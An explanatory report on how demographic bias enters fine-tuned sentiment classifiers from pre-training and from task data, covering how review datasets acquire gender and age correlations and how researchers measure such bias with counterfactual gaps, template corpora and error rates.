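# Bias from fine-tuning data and how it combines with bias from pre-training

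## What do pre-training, fine-tuning and bias mean here?

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of writing. Pre-training is the initial training on general text, and it produces a base model. Most practical jobs are narrower, such as flagging abusive comments or telling whether a review is favourable. One common way to prepare a model for such a job is fine-tuning, which means training the base model a little further on examples of the job, called the task data.

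People wrote both bodies of text, and both link groups of people with other things, such as men with certain jobs, women with certain adjectives, and a dialect with angry posts. The finished model's output can reflect links from either source. Sentiment classification, the sorting of texts by the opinion they express, is convenient for studying this because star-rated reviews are plentiful. The results also matter outside research, since firms already screen customer calls and sales leads for sentiment (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020, *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg*).

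### One review through the pipeline

Pre-training produces a base model. The kind that classifiers typically use learns by guessing words in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the process for BERT, the best-known model of this kind. The training software hides or alters 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary for each of those places. Given "lunch was" and a blank, it should come to favour "delicious" over "gasp". Nobody has to label the data, because the original text contains the answers. BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and books, going through them roughly 40 times. Chatbot models predict the next word instead, but both kinds have to learn which words tend to occur together in order to guess well.

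The base model turns the film review into lists of numbers. It splits the text into pieces, represents each piece as a list of 768 numbers, and passes the lists through twelve layers. Each layer adjusts every list based on all the others, so "thin" gets different numbers beside "plot" than beside "ice". A special marker at the start of the text also gets a list, which represents the review as a whole.

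None of these numbers is a class label, so engineers attach a small classification layer, usually called a head. For three classes (positive, negative, neutral), the head is a 768-by-3 grid of weights. It produces three scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that sum to one. For star ratings, the grid has five columns. The three-class head adds 2,304 weights to a base model that has about 100 million. The head's weights start at small random values, so its first outputs are worthless.

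Fine-tuning fixes that by running labelled reviews through the whole stack, comparing each output with its label, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. These adjustments can be limited to the head or extend into the base model. Jurafsky and Martin note that decent performance typically takes only minimal changes to the base model, often confined to the last few layers. The base model therefore probably keeps many of the associations it had with "she" or "my husband" before fine-tuning, though the head may not use them.

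According to Jurafsky and Martin, prompting has replaced fine-tuning as the usual way to use a pre-trained model. Prompting means instructing the model in plain language without changing its weights. For classification, though, an earlier draft of their *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) describes training on labelled examples as the most common method.

### What training rewards

The measure of mismatch is the loss, and the usual formula for it is cross-entropy. With two classes, let y be 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, and let ŷ be the model's probability that the review is positive. Then

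L = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a classifier that assigns a film review a 0.70 chance of being positive. If the label is positive, the loss is −log 0.70, about 0.36. If the label is negative, it is −log 0.30, about 1.2. The formula doesn't take into account why the classifier made its prediction, so a right answer reached for a silly reason gets the same low loss as one reached for a good reason.

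The rule for updating weights also takes no account of why a feature accompanies an answer. In logistic regression, the simplest classifier and a close relative of the head, each update subtracts a multiple of (ŷ − y)x from the weight, where ŷ − y is the error and x is the value of the weight's feature. That multiple is the learning rate. The textbook's example is a positive review with three favourable words and two unfavourable ones, with all weights starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.1. After one step, the weight on favourable words is 0.15. The weight on unfavourable words also rises, to 0.10, merely because those words were present when the answer was "positive". Later reviews will correct this only because unfavourable words mostly appear in bad reviews.

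A classifier can also learn from a feature that has no bearing on the film. Suppose that in some dataset the phrase "my husband" appears in 100 reviews, 80 of them positive, and the remaining reviews are split evenly between positive and negative. A classifier that uses only that phrase minimizes its loss by giving those 100 reviews a 0.80 chance of being positive. Training will therefore give the phrase a weight of log 4, about 1.39, which cuts the average loss on those reviews from 0.69 to 0.50. In a real classifier, other words account for much of the label, so the phrase gets a smaller weight, but it tends to keep some weight as long as it improves on the predictions made from those words. The phrase is a demographic cue, meaning a feature of a text that signals a group. Pronouns, names, dialect forms and habits of style can also be demographic cues.

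Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the general point for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and argue that ordinary training distinguishes between features only by whether they are useful. In one experiment, they altered photographs imperceptibly so that an existing classifier would put them in a different class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new classifier on them. The new labels looked wrong to people, but the new classifier still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so it had learned real patterns that people cannot see. The paper is about how easily small changes fool a model, not about social groups, but its argument also applies to bias against social groups because it depends only on what the loss measures.

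The common name for an unwanted link of this sort is a spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a correlation between labels and non-essential features of the input, one that tends to change when the data come from somewhere else. This definition suits the background of a photograph, but it suits people less well. If women really did give romantic comedies more stars, on every site and in every year, the link would hold up on new data, yet one might still object to a classifier that reads a lukewarm review as warmer because a woman seems to have written it.

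Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) covers 287 papers and sorts them by the kind of reason they give, with some papers giving more than one. In 44% of the papers, the reason is that the correlation fails on unseen data; in 36%, that it is irrelevant to the task; and in 28%, that it does harm. In a smaller group, the test is whether a human would rely on it. Calling a correlation "spurious" is therefore partly a judgement about what a model should rely on. A definition broad enough to cover all of these uses is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but should not guide the prediction.

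### Bias and harm

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses "bias" for statistical associations that result in harm to historically marginalised groups. Because an association and its consequences are easier to study separately, "bias" here means the association and "harm" means its effect on people.

Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, already use the word in the bare statistical sense, and warn readers that others reserve it for disparities that society finds objectionable. They counted words in Wikipedia biographies and found "presiding" and "oversee" over-represented in those of men, "modelling" and "cooking" in those of women. That is bias before anyone has built anything with it. (The constant that a classifier adds to its weighted sum also goes by the name "bias term", which has nothing to do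 with people.)

Harm comes in two broad kinds. A representational harm demeans a group or describes it as worse. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2018 test of 200 sentiment systems by Kiritchenko and Mohammad, in which most systems scored sentences containing African American first names as more negative than the same sentences with European American ones. An allocational harm denies someone a resource or opportunity. Steed and colleagues give the example of a classifier that infers occupations from online biographies and recognises surgeons less often when the biography uses "she". An employer that relied on it might not contact some qualified women.

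Classifier bias here means a systematic difference between groups in the fine-tuned model's outputs or errors. It can be measured on the model alone, but showing that it causes harm also requires an argument about how people use the model, because the same gap can be trivial in one setting and harmful in another. If a classifier scores women's film reviews a tenth of a star too high, a studio's averages shift slightly. If the same classifier decides which callers to a complaints line sound angry enough to reach a person quickly, women may wait longer.

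### Who wrote it, and whom it is about

Here are two invented reviews.

- "She plays the detective, and she is the only reason to stay to the end."
- "ok so I was NOT ready for that ending, cried on the bus home lol"

The first is about a woman and reveals little about its author. If changing "she" to "he" changes the score, the classifier has subject bias, meaning its output depends on whom the text is about. The second describes only the writer and contains no gendered words, but its lower case, all-caps "NOT" and "lol" may be more common among some groups than others. If a group that writes this way also gives high ratings in the task data, a classifier can learn to raise the score for the style itself. That would be author bias, where the output depends on who wrote the text.

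The distinction comes from Dinan and colleagues, who separate the gender of the person a text is about from that of the person speaking and that of the person addressed, though the last seldom matters in a review. They also trained classifiers to guess each one. The classifier for authors was right 78% of the time about authors and 47% of the time about subjects, which is no better than chance. The classifier for subjects scored 70% on subjects and 68% on authors. So the cues differ but overlap. For example, "my husband" mentions a man and suggests that a woman is writing.

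Subject bias is easier to test than author bias because changing a single word can isolate it. Rewriting a text in another group's style changes many words, and two real authors usually differ in what they thought of the film as well as in how they write. A writer's style can also change with their opinion. Poria and colleagues describe a writer who praises in strong words and complains in mild ones. A classifier trained mostly on other people's writing could easily mistake this writer's complaints for half-hearted ones.

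The two biases may have different origins too. A base model has processed "she" in a huge range of contexts before it is fine-tuned on reviews, whereas the review data are a likely source of the link between a habit of style and a star rating. This is only a plausible guess at this stage, but it is reason enough not to assume that a finding about one bias applies to the other.

### Two ways in

Poria and colleagues list three sources of bias in sentiment systems: word representations learned from general text, the design of the model, and the training data. Their main example of bias from design is a system that takes the author's gender or location as an extra input. A classifier that receives only the text can't become biased in this way, so the most likely sources of its bias are the general text and the training data.

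Pre-training bias consists of the associations the base model already holds between groups and other things. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured it in more than 780 snapshots of models in training. They checked how often each snapshot gave a stereotyped sentence ("Italy is known for being full of lazy people") a higher probability than its opposite (the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy"). In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotyped sentences formed within about the first 7% of pre-training, as the model learned basic language. It then stayed roughly level, even through the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The preference also tended to be stronger where the stereotyped words occur together more often in the training text.

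Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. That is a reasonable reading of the preferences they measured, but preferring one sentence over another is quite different from making a decision on a task. The later training stages they studied also teach general helpfulness and problem-solving, so fine-tuning on a narrow dataset with its own skewed labels might have a different effect.

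Task-data bias is a correlation between demographic groups and labels in the fine-tuning data. For example, a dataset of reviews has this bias if most of the reviews by women are positive, regardless of any bias already in the base model.

The bias transfer hypothesis, as Steed and colleagues describe it, holds that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pre-trained model carry over through fine-tuning into the task, where they can do further harm. They mention a "weaker version", in which the base model at least mostly determines the harm. In their regression, a strong version predicts that pre-training bias should have a significant effect on classifier bias, and a larger one than task-data bias has. Since even their "weaker version" is a strong claim, it is more useful to distinguish a strong form, in which the base model is the main source of classifier bias, from a weak form,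 in which some pre-training bias gets through and makes a detectable difference. A developer who believes the strong form should focus mainly on which base model to pick. Under the weak form, working on the task data could still be more effective.

"Transfer" also suggests a cause, but Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) caution in *Bias after Prompting* that the literature, including their own study, mostly establishes correlation. For example, if web text and a collection of biographies both pair nurses with "she", a base model trained on the web text and a classifier fine-tuned on the biographies will show similar biases even if the classifier inherited none from the base model. Distinguishing this from transfer takes an experiment that changes either pre-training or fine-tuning and holds the other fixed.

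The evidence therefore has to answer several questions:

- Do ordinary task datasets tie groups to labels strongly enough for a classifier to pick the link up, and does it do so for authors, for subjects, or for both?
- When the base model and the task data both hold associations about a group, do the effects add, or does the later training overwrite the earlier? What happens to groups that the task data hardly mention?
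- Would the same fine-tuning produce the same gap from a different base model, or from one with no pre-training at all?
- Do the answers hold for other tasks, and for models that people adapt by prompting?
- If a developer rebalances the task data or deletes the demographic terms, does the gap close?

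## How does a task dataset come to carry demographic correlations?

A set of reviews can link a demographic group to a label simply because different people review different things, even if the reviewers are unprejudiced and agree with one another. An invented dataset illustrates this, and several of the ways real datasets acquire such correlations are variations on it.

### A face cream and a beard trimmer

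Suppose a shop collects 5,000 reviews of a face cream and 5,000 of a beard trimmer. 80% of the cream reviews are positive, compared with 50% of the trimmer reviews. Women wrote 90% of the cream reviews and 10% of the trimmer reviews. For each product, women and men give the same share of positive reviews.

| | Women's reviews | Positive | Men's reviews | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face cream | 4,500 | 3,600 (80%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |
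| Beard trimmer | 500 | 250 (50%) | 4,500 | 2,250 (50%) |
| Both | 5,000 | 3,850 (77%) | 5,000 | 2,650 (53%) |

Neither product has a gender gap, but the pooled data have one of 24 points. The product is a confounder because it affects both who writes the review and how likely the review is to be positive, so gender and label are correlated although neither influences the other.

A short formula gives the size of the gap. Let w be the share of women's reviews that are about the cream and m the same share for men, and let c and t be the positive rates of the cream and the trimmer. Women's overall positive rate is wc + (1 − w)t, and men's is mc + (1 − m)t. Subtracting one from the other leaves

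gap = (w − m)(c − t) = (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.24

The gap disappears if women and men review the same mix of products, or if customers like the products equally. If the same customers liked the trimmer more than the cream, the gap would reverse and women would look like the harsher reviewers.

A text classifier receives the text of a review but not the writer's gender. Suppose that 40% of women's reviews and 20% of men's contain "so" before an adjective, as in "so soft", regardless of the product or the writer's opinion of it. The phrase then appears in 2,000 reviews by women, 1,540 of them positive, and in 1,000 by men, 530 of them positive. Overall, 69% of reviews with the phrase are positive, compared with 63% of those without it. Any other writing habit more common among women would predict a positive label in the same way, and would predict it more strongly if women accounted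 for a larger share of its uses.

Among the cream reviews, 80% are positive whether or not they contain the phrase, so it doesn't help predict sentiment there. The phrase is therefore less useful to a classifier that can identify the product from words like "beard". But many reviews don't indicate the product ("so happy with this, arrived in two days"). The presence of such cues in the data doesn't establish that classifiers use them.

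The same thing can happen with real reviews only if women and men review different products, those products earn different ratings, and the writing reveals something about the writer.

### Who buys what, and whom the pictures show

Most review datasets don't record who wrote the reviews. Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies, is a partial exception because its users can state their gender and year of birth. In *User review sites as a resource for large-scale sociolinguistic studies*, Hovy, Johannsen and Søgaard proposed such sites as a source of language data because they include this kind of information, which is usually missing or unreliable in social media posts.

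Women and men clearly review different things in the Trustpilot data. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, found that men most often reviewed sellers of computers and accessories, while women most often reviewed pet suppliers. He describes the two distributions over categories as almost opposites, apart from hotels and fashion accessories, although they correlate moderately (0.49, where 1 means the same ranking).

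The split can be much milder within a single category. Wan, Ni and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Marketing Bias in Product Recommendations*, studied Amazon reviews of electronics pictured with people. They used face-detection software to sort the products by whether the pictures showed women, men or both, and inferred each reviewer's gender from whether they mostly bought women's or men's clothing. Women wrote 34,259 reviews of products pictured only with women, compared with about 32,786 expected if the picture and the reviewer's gender were unrelated.

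That excess is statistically solid but small. By their counts, products shown only with women make up 39.5% of women's reviews and 36.1% of men's, so w − m in the formula above is about 0.034, compared with 0.8 for the cream and the trimmer. Even if the share of positive reviews were 30 percentage points higher for these products than for the rest, the pooled gender gap would be only about one point. This kind of correlation can be much larger in a dataset that mixes pet food with computer parts than in one that covers only electronics.

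The ratings in the electronics data resemble the invented example. Average ratings differed clearly between the picture groups, but the difference between women's and men's ratings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061), and there was no sign that women and men rated products shown with women differently. Groups of products are therefore documented to differ in both audience and rating. It is plausible, but not documented, that audience and rating are correlated strongly enough in a typical sentiment dataset to matter, because that depends on which products the collectors happened to include.

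Wan and colleagues draw on a theory from marketing research to explain why a product's picture might affect who buys it. The theory holds that people prefer products whose image matches how they see themselves, so a woman may pass over an exercise armband that the seller shows only on men. But sellers may also choose models who look like their existing customers, and Wan and colleagues make no causal claim. Either way, the classifier receives reviews in which the type of product is correlated with the reviewer's demographic group.

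Their second dataset, from the women's clothing site ModCloth, groups customers by body size. Every product came in the full range of sizes, but the site showed some only on a slim model. Customers who bought larger sizes wrote 7,038 reviews of those products, about 755 fewer than expected, and also gave them lower ratings. The groups therefore differ in their opinions of the same kind of product, which the cream-and-trimmer example assumes they do not. The difference may well reflect the clothes, since customers in smaller sizes more often said that items fitted them. If a classifier learned from these reviews to associate mentions of plus sizes with low ratings, that association would be partly true of ModCloth but quite wrong for a shop whose larger sizes fit better.

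The year of collection matters too. The ModCloth reviews written up to 2014 show no detectable link between the customer's size and the model in the picture, but the reviews from every later period show one.

### What the writing reveals

A text classifier can pick up demographic correlations only because women and men, or old and young people, write differently. These differences are smaller and less stable than people tend to assume.

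*The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2022) describes a classifier that used the text of a single Amazon review to predict the gender suggested by the reviewer's user name, and was right 75% of the time. Some of the words that a simpler version relied on, such as "cute" and "love", could reflect writing style, while others, such as "drive" and "game", seem to reflect the product being reviewed. If a classifier predicts "man" because a review is about a hard drive, it has learned a correlation between gender and buying hard drives.

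Balancing the topics is one way to separate topic from style. *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* (2022) used Trustpilot reviews from five countries, with equal numbers of women and men in each of the most common topics. A fine-tuned model then scored about 60 out of 100 on average at guessing gender, where random guessing would score about 50. The Amazon and Trustpilot studies used different models and texts, so the lower score can't all be attributed to removing topic. Still, it suggests that style in a single review is a weak signal of gender.

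The most thorough check, *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling* (2024), used other kinds of text. Chen, Roth and Falenska tested classifiers that guess an author's gender and age from online conversations in English and Spanish and from English blogs. They combined all the posts by each author, which gave the classifiers much more text than a single review would. With equal numbers of women and men, the best classifier was right about gender 64% of the time for the English conversations and 79% for the blogs. When they trained it on one English dataset and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to 55% for the conversations and 69% for the blogs.

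They also looked at the style features directly, and few consistently distinguished women from men. Women used more adjectives than men in the English conversations but fewer in the Spanish ones. The errors were also related to topic. Men who wrote about shoes and handbags were more likely to be misclassified as women, and women who wrote about games were more likely to be misclassified as men.

A stylistic cue can affect a classifier even if it doesn't mark women's writing everywhere, as long as it does so in the task data. Chen and colleagues' findings are therefore strong evidence against a general "female style" but rather weak evidence against demographic correlations within a given dataset.

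Some differences between women's and men's reviews seem fairly steady. Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015), in *Cross-lingual syntactic variation over age and gender*, found in review-site text from several languages that women are more likely to join verb phrases with a conjunction, as in "opened the box and burst out laughing". Otterbacher (2013), in *Gender, writing and ranking in review forums*, found clear differences in style and content between women's and men's film reviews on IMDb. Men more often discussed a film's success and special effects and wrote in the third person, while women more often discussed characters and wrote as "I".

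These differences can be small. In *Learning the Lingo?*, Hemphill and Otterbacher (2012) examined 199,166 reviews by the 100 most prolific women and 100 most prolific men among reviewers of IMDb's top films. Women used more pronouns overall and more first-person pronouns, but gender accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each. A classifier may still get a useful signal by combining many such weak cues.

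Age and gender groups also differ slightly in vocabulary. Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2021), in *The Effect of Round-Trip Translation on Fairness in Sentiment Analysis*, split Danish Trustpilot reviewers into six groups by age and gender and measured how much each group's use of the 1,000 most common words differed from the overall average. The differences were small for all six groups, but men aged 43 to 55 were by far the closest to the average.

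### Who bothers to post

In the cream-and-trimmer example, women and men rate each product alike, but in real reviews women's ratings are a little higher. Bayerl, Dover and colleagues found this across 1.2 billion observations from five platforms in *Gender rating gap in online reviews*. Hovy saw the same tendency on Trustpilot, where people over 45 were also slightly more positive than people under 35.

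Differences in the products women and men review don't seem to explain the gender gap. Dolan (2024), in *Researchers discover surprising gender gap in online reviews on “a gigantic scale”*, reports that the gap remained after the researchers accounted for category and location. The researchers then asked people in the United States to judge computer-generated paintings in one experiment and short pieces of music in another, with more than 1,100 participants in each. Women's and men's private opinions were about the same, but women who disliked the work were less willing to post a review than men who disliked it. In the music experiment, this reluctance was associated with a greater fear of being judged. The researchers' own account, *Behind-the-Paper*, adds that satisfied women and men were about equally likely to post.

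Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men buy the face cream, and 800 of each like it. If 20% of the satisfied customers in each group post a review, each group contributes 160 positive reviews. If 20% of the dissatisfied men but only 15% of the dissatisfied women also post, men contribute 40 negative reviews and women 30. Women's reviews are then 84% positive and men's 80%, even though the same share of each group liked the cream. Accounting for the product doesn't remove this gap, because it appears among reviews of the same product.

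The rating gap is about as well documented as anything in this area, but there is much less evidence for the explanation. Judging a painting in a study is quite different from deciding whether to complain about a kettle under one's own name, and people on real platforms may have other motives.

Unequal posting can also let a few individuals shape a dataset's correlations. *You Write Like You Eat* (2019) describes a Yelp collection of more than five million reviews in which a small number of authors wrote most of the text and most authors left only one review. On IMDb, the prolific men whom Hemphill and Otterbacher studied had written a median of 1,187 reviews each, and the prolific women 183.5. One man had written 8,167. If a few men like him rate films harshly and use many semicolons, semicolons will predict low ratings and, in that dataset, will also look like a male habit. Some correlations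 that appear demographic may therefore come from the habits of a few prolific reviewers. A collector could check for this by limiting how many reviews each author contributes.

### From stars to labels

A sentiment classifier usually needs two or three classes, so researchers have to convert star ratings into classes, and there is no standard way to do it. Hovy counted one star as negative, three as neutral and five as positive, and left out reviews with two or four. Christiansen and colleagues counted one to three stars as negative and four or five as positive, which gave them 8,257 negative reviews and 140,983 positive ones.

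The choice of rule can enlarge or hide a difference between groups. If ten in every hundred women give four stars where similar men would give three, women's average is 0.1 stars higher, and under the second rule their share of positive labels is ten points higher. If those ten women instead give five stars where similar men would give four, the average differs by the same 0.1 stars, but the labels don't differ. So one has to count the labels to find how strongly gender correlates with them in a dataset built from those platforms, because a gap in average stars, like the one in the platform data, doesn't show this by itself.

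Social media posts have no star ratings, so developers sometimes use emoji as sentiment labels instead. They treat a post with a smiling face as positive, then delete the face and train the classifier on the remaining words. The labels are reliable only to the extent that everyone means the same thing by the same emoji. If younger writers use a crying face for laughter and older writers use it for grief, the label errors will correlate with age, as will the slang in the posts. This mechanism is plausible, but establishing it for a particular dataset would require comparing the labels with what the writers meant.

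### When someone else supplies the label

With star ratings, the author of the text also supplies the label. In many other datasets, including most collections of abusive comments, paid annotators read each text and label it. The correlation can then also come from the annotators, so two groups could write equally mild posts and still receive different labels.

The best-known evidence comes from Sap and colleagues. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. It also reported an experiment in which annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. Since the tweets were the same, at least part of the correlation came from how annotators read them, not from the collection of more hostile posts in that dialect.

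Readers who vote on whether a review was useful are the closest thing reviews have to annotators, and a developer could use their votes as labels for a classifier that picks out good reviews. In an earlier study of reviews of IMDb's 250 favourite films, which Hemphill and Otterbacher summarise, the median review by a man had a usefulness score of 0.67, meaning that two thirds of voters found it useful, while the median for women was zero. Otterbacher found that this score predicted the author's gender better than any feature of the writing did. Labels made from these votes would correlate strongly with gender, whatever the cause.

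The cause is hard to isolate because women's and men's reviews also differ in length and content. *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* partly controls for this by comparing Amazon reviews matched on date, length, readability, sentiment, category and product rating, but posted under user names that suggested different genders. How helpful readers found the reviews did not differ overall, but readers favoured those under men's names in electronics and women's names in beauty products. The matched reviews were only similar, so their content may still explain some of this.

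Annotators usually don't see a user name, but they can sometimes tell a writer's gender from the text. In the same study, three volunteers read 300 reviews and guessed the gender of each writer. The majority judged 35 reviews "definitely female" and 18 "definitely male", and was wrong about only one of those 53. For the rest, the volunteers were unsure, split, or fairly often mistaken. An annotator's expectations about women or men could therefore influence the labels, at least for the more obvious texts. They plausibly change sentiment labels in particular, but the votes on helpfulness don't prove it, because judging whether a review is helpful depends far more on taste than judging whether its writer liked the film.

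### Where the reviews come from

Trustpilot is a Danish company, and its demographic data are more complete for Danish users. Hovy could establish a gender for 87% of Danish users, partly by guessing from first names, but for only 47% of German ones. He had an age for 23% of Danish users and 3% of French ones. As a result, about 44% of the roughly 576,000 reviews that *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* sets aside for sentiment classification by gender are Danish. The rest come from Britain, France, Germany and the United States.

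Country can then create the same kind of correlation as the product did in the invented example. The 2022 study adapted its models using reviews from younger and older users. People under 35 wrote 64% of the American reviews and 46% of the British ones. If a developer pools the two countries, American reviews make up 35% of the younger group's total and 20% of the older group's. Suppose Americans also rated ten points more positively. The formula would then give a gap of about 1.5 points between young and old, and American spelling would be weakly associated with both youth and satisfaction. The age difference is documented, but the rating difference is an assumption that anyone with the reviews can test.

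People who state their age on a profile may write or rate differently from people who don't, so even a careful measurement of these correlations describes only the users who stated their age.

### Reviews about women

A dataset can link a label to the people its texts describe, as well as to the people who wrote them. If films with female leads were mostly in a genre that reviewers mark down, the word "she" in a review would predict a low rating even if no reviewer thought less of the actresses.

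Mishra, Mishra and Rathee (2019), in *Examining the Presence of Gender Bias in Customer Reviews Using Word Embedding*, looked for associations between gender and character traits in 7.9 million Amazon reviews of film DVDs and 3.4 million Yelp reviews of restaurants. They used GloVe, which gives each word a list of numbers based on the words around it, so that words from similar contexts are close together. Words for women were closer to negative traits such as "fickle", "impulsive" and "lazy" than to positive ones such as "loyal" and "sensible", while words for men were closer to the positive traits.

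This documents a gendered association in the kind of text that developers use for sentiment classification. The association is not yet a correlation with the label, because a reviewer can call a heroine impulsive and still give the film five stars. Mishra and colleagues measured which words occur together and did not measure how those words relate to star ratings.

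## How is demographic bias in a sentiment classifier measured?

Correlations in the task data matter only if they affect the classifier's scores. The usual check is to swap one demographic term in a text, score both versions and subtract. If "he carries the film" gets 0.90 and "she carries the film" gets 0.80, the counterfactual score gap is 0.10. The swapped word must have caused the gap, because nothing else in the sentence changed.

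### Averaging the gaps

A single pair proves little, so researchers average over many. For pair i, let dᵢ be the score of the version about a man minus the score of the version about a woman. Over n pairs,

mean gap = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

mean absolute gap = (1/n) Σ |dᵢ|

The two can give very different impressions of the same classifier, as four invented pairs show.

| Sentence | "He" | "She" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
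| He/She carries the film. | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| He/She shouts through every scene. | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| He/She is convincing as the captain. | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| He/She is lovely with the children. | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.15 |

The mean gap is zero because the gaps that favour men cancel those that favour women, but the mean absolute gap is 0.125. *Gender Bias in BERT* (Jentzsch and Turan, 2023) therefore reports both, the first for the direction of the bias and the second for its size. The mean absolute gap has a weakness too. If a classifier's scores change erratically with any change of wording, those changes add up instead of cancelling, because absolute gaps can't be negative.

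### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

This test for sentiment systems goes back to Kiritchenko and Mohammad's *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018). They wrote eleven templates, such as "The conversation with <person> was <emotion word>", and filled the person slot with each of 60 names and phrases ("Latisha", "Adam", "my daughter", "this man"). Seven of the templates also had a second slot, which they filled with each of 20 emotion words. The resulting 8,640 English sentences make up the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

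Fifty teams in a competition to rate the emotion in tweets also had to run their systems on these sentences, without knowing why. The 219 systems each rated either sentiment or the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 36 that rated sentiment, 22 consistently gave higher scores to sentences about women and 9 to sentences about men, while 5 showed no statistically significant difference. For race, 29 of the 36 gave higher scores to sentences with European American names and 4 to those with African American names.

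Most of the gaps were small. Among the systems with a significant difference, the average gap was at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale, although the largest for any pair was 0.34. A system's scores could still vary with gender even if it had no significant difference. On the anger task, the scores of the 12 such systems moved by about 0.04 on average in each direction, more than twice as far as those of the other systems, but the gaps largely cancelled, as in the table above. Most systems without a significant difference were also poor at rating real tweets.

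Kiritchenko and Mohammad couldn't determine where the biases came from, because the teams had used many different word lists, pre-trained representations and extra datasets. Their own baseline, a simple model (a support vector machine) that learned only from the words in the competition's training tweets, was also slightly biased, so labelled data alone can produce some demographic bias. The distance between the baseline's lowest and highest gender gaps was 0.09 to 0.2, depending on the task. For race, it was under 0.002.

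On sentiment, however, the baseline rated sentences with African American names very slightly higher, while most systems rated them lower. This suggests, but only weakly, that most systems' lower ratings came from something other than the training tweets. The differences were tiny, and a neural network might have learned something else from the same tweets.

### What a small gap means in practice

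In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) use 3% of the score range as a visual guide for their results. A scale from one to five stars has a range of four stars, so 3% is 0.12 stars. A mean gap of 0.12 could arise because twelve reviews in every hundred lose one star when "he" becomes "she", or because three in every hundred fall from five stars to one. The researchers call the 3% line arbitrary, since a smaller gap may still be unacceptable in some applications.

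The two cases are equivalent for a studio that only looks at average ratings. But if a shop sends every one-star review to a manager, the second classifier would raise three false alarms per hundred reviews, while the first might raise none.

A confusion matrix distinguishes such cases. It normally compares a classifier's predictions with the true labels, but here it compares the predictions for the two versions of each sentence. This one describes 100 invented pairs:

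| | "She" version: negative | "She" version: neutral | "She" version: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He" version: negative | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| "He" version: neutral | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| "He" version: positive | 0 | 4 | 34 |

The diagonal holds the 84 pairs whose label didn't change. Below it are 12 pairs in which the woman's version got a worse label, and above it are 4 in which it got a better one. If each step between classes counts as one point, the mean gap is 0.08 and the mean absolute gap is 0.16. Half of the changes are from neutral to negative, which can't be seen from either mean. A developer would want to know this if the firm acts only on negative reviews. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a similar concentration in a Japanese classifier, whose label often moved from neutral to very negative when the person was changed to a member of a racial minority.

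### Error rates by group

The counterfactual test doesn't require anyone to know the right score, because both versions should get the same one. Another family of measures compares how often the classifier is wrong about each group. For a group g,

true positive rate = positive texts from g that the classifier labels positive ÷ all positive texts from g

false positive rate = negative texts from g that the classifier labels positive ÷ all negative texts from g

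Suppose women wrote 600 positive and 400 negative reviews, and men wrote the same numbers. The classifier correctly labels 540 of the women's positive reviews and 480 of the men's, so the true positive rates are 0.90 and 0.80, and the true positive rate gap is 0.10. It also wrongly labels 60 of the women's negative reviews and 32 of the men's as positive, so the false positive rates are 0.15 and 0.08. Both rates are higher for women, so the classifier is more likely to label a review positive if a woman wrote it.

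Comparing only texts with the same true label matters because women's ratings are slightly higher on many platforms. Even a perfect classifier would label a larger share of women's reviews than men's as positive, but its error rates would be the same for both groups. The method depends on the labels being right. If annotators wrongly marked harmless posts in one dialect as abusive, a classifier that copied their mistakes would look accurate.

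Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on the task. In a filter for abusive comments, a false positive blocks a comment that isn't abusive, and a false negative lets abuse reach its target.

In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) found 26 measures of this sort in 146 papers and showed that 22 of them are variants of three basic comparisons. Among those 22, all the counterfactual measures use the classifier's probabilities, whereas 13 of the 16 group measures use its final decisions. A drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 affects measures that use probabilities but usually not those that use decisions, so two studies can disagree about a classifier only because they measured different outputs.

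### Why templates miss most author bias

Apart from a few phrases such as "my husband", the Equity Evaluation Corpus tests only for subject bias, which is bias based on the person a sentence describes. For example, it changes "my son feels devastated" to "my daughter feels devastated" but keeps the writer's spelling, punctuation and phrasing the same. All its sentences are short and in standard English, so a classifier that had learned to add half a star for "lol" could pass the test. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left texts by different groups of authors for later work.

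Jentzsch and Turan used real film reviews instead of templates, but their test still measures bias about the person discussed, as they state. They made an all-male and an all-female version of each review in their test data by replacing the gendered words. They repeated the test with lists of 5, 17 and 341 word pairs because they expected the result to depend heavily on which words count as gendered.

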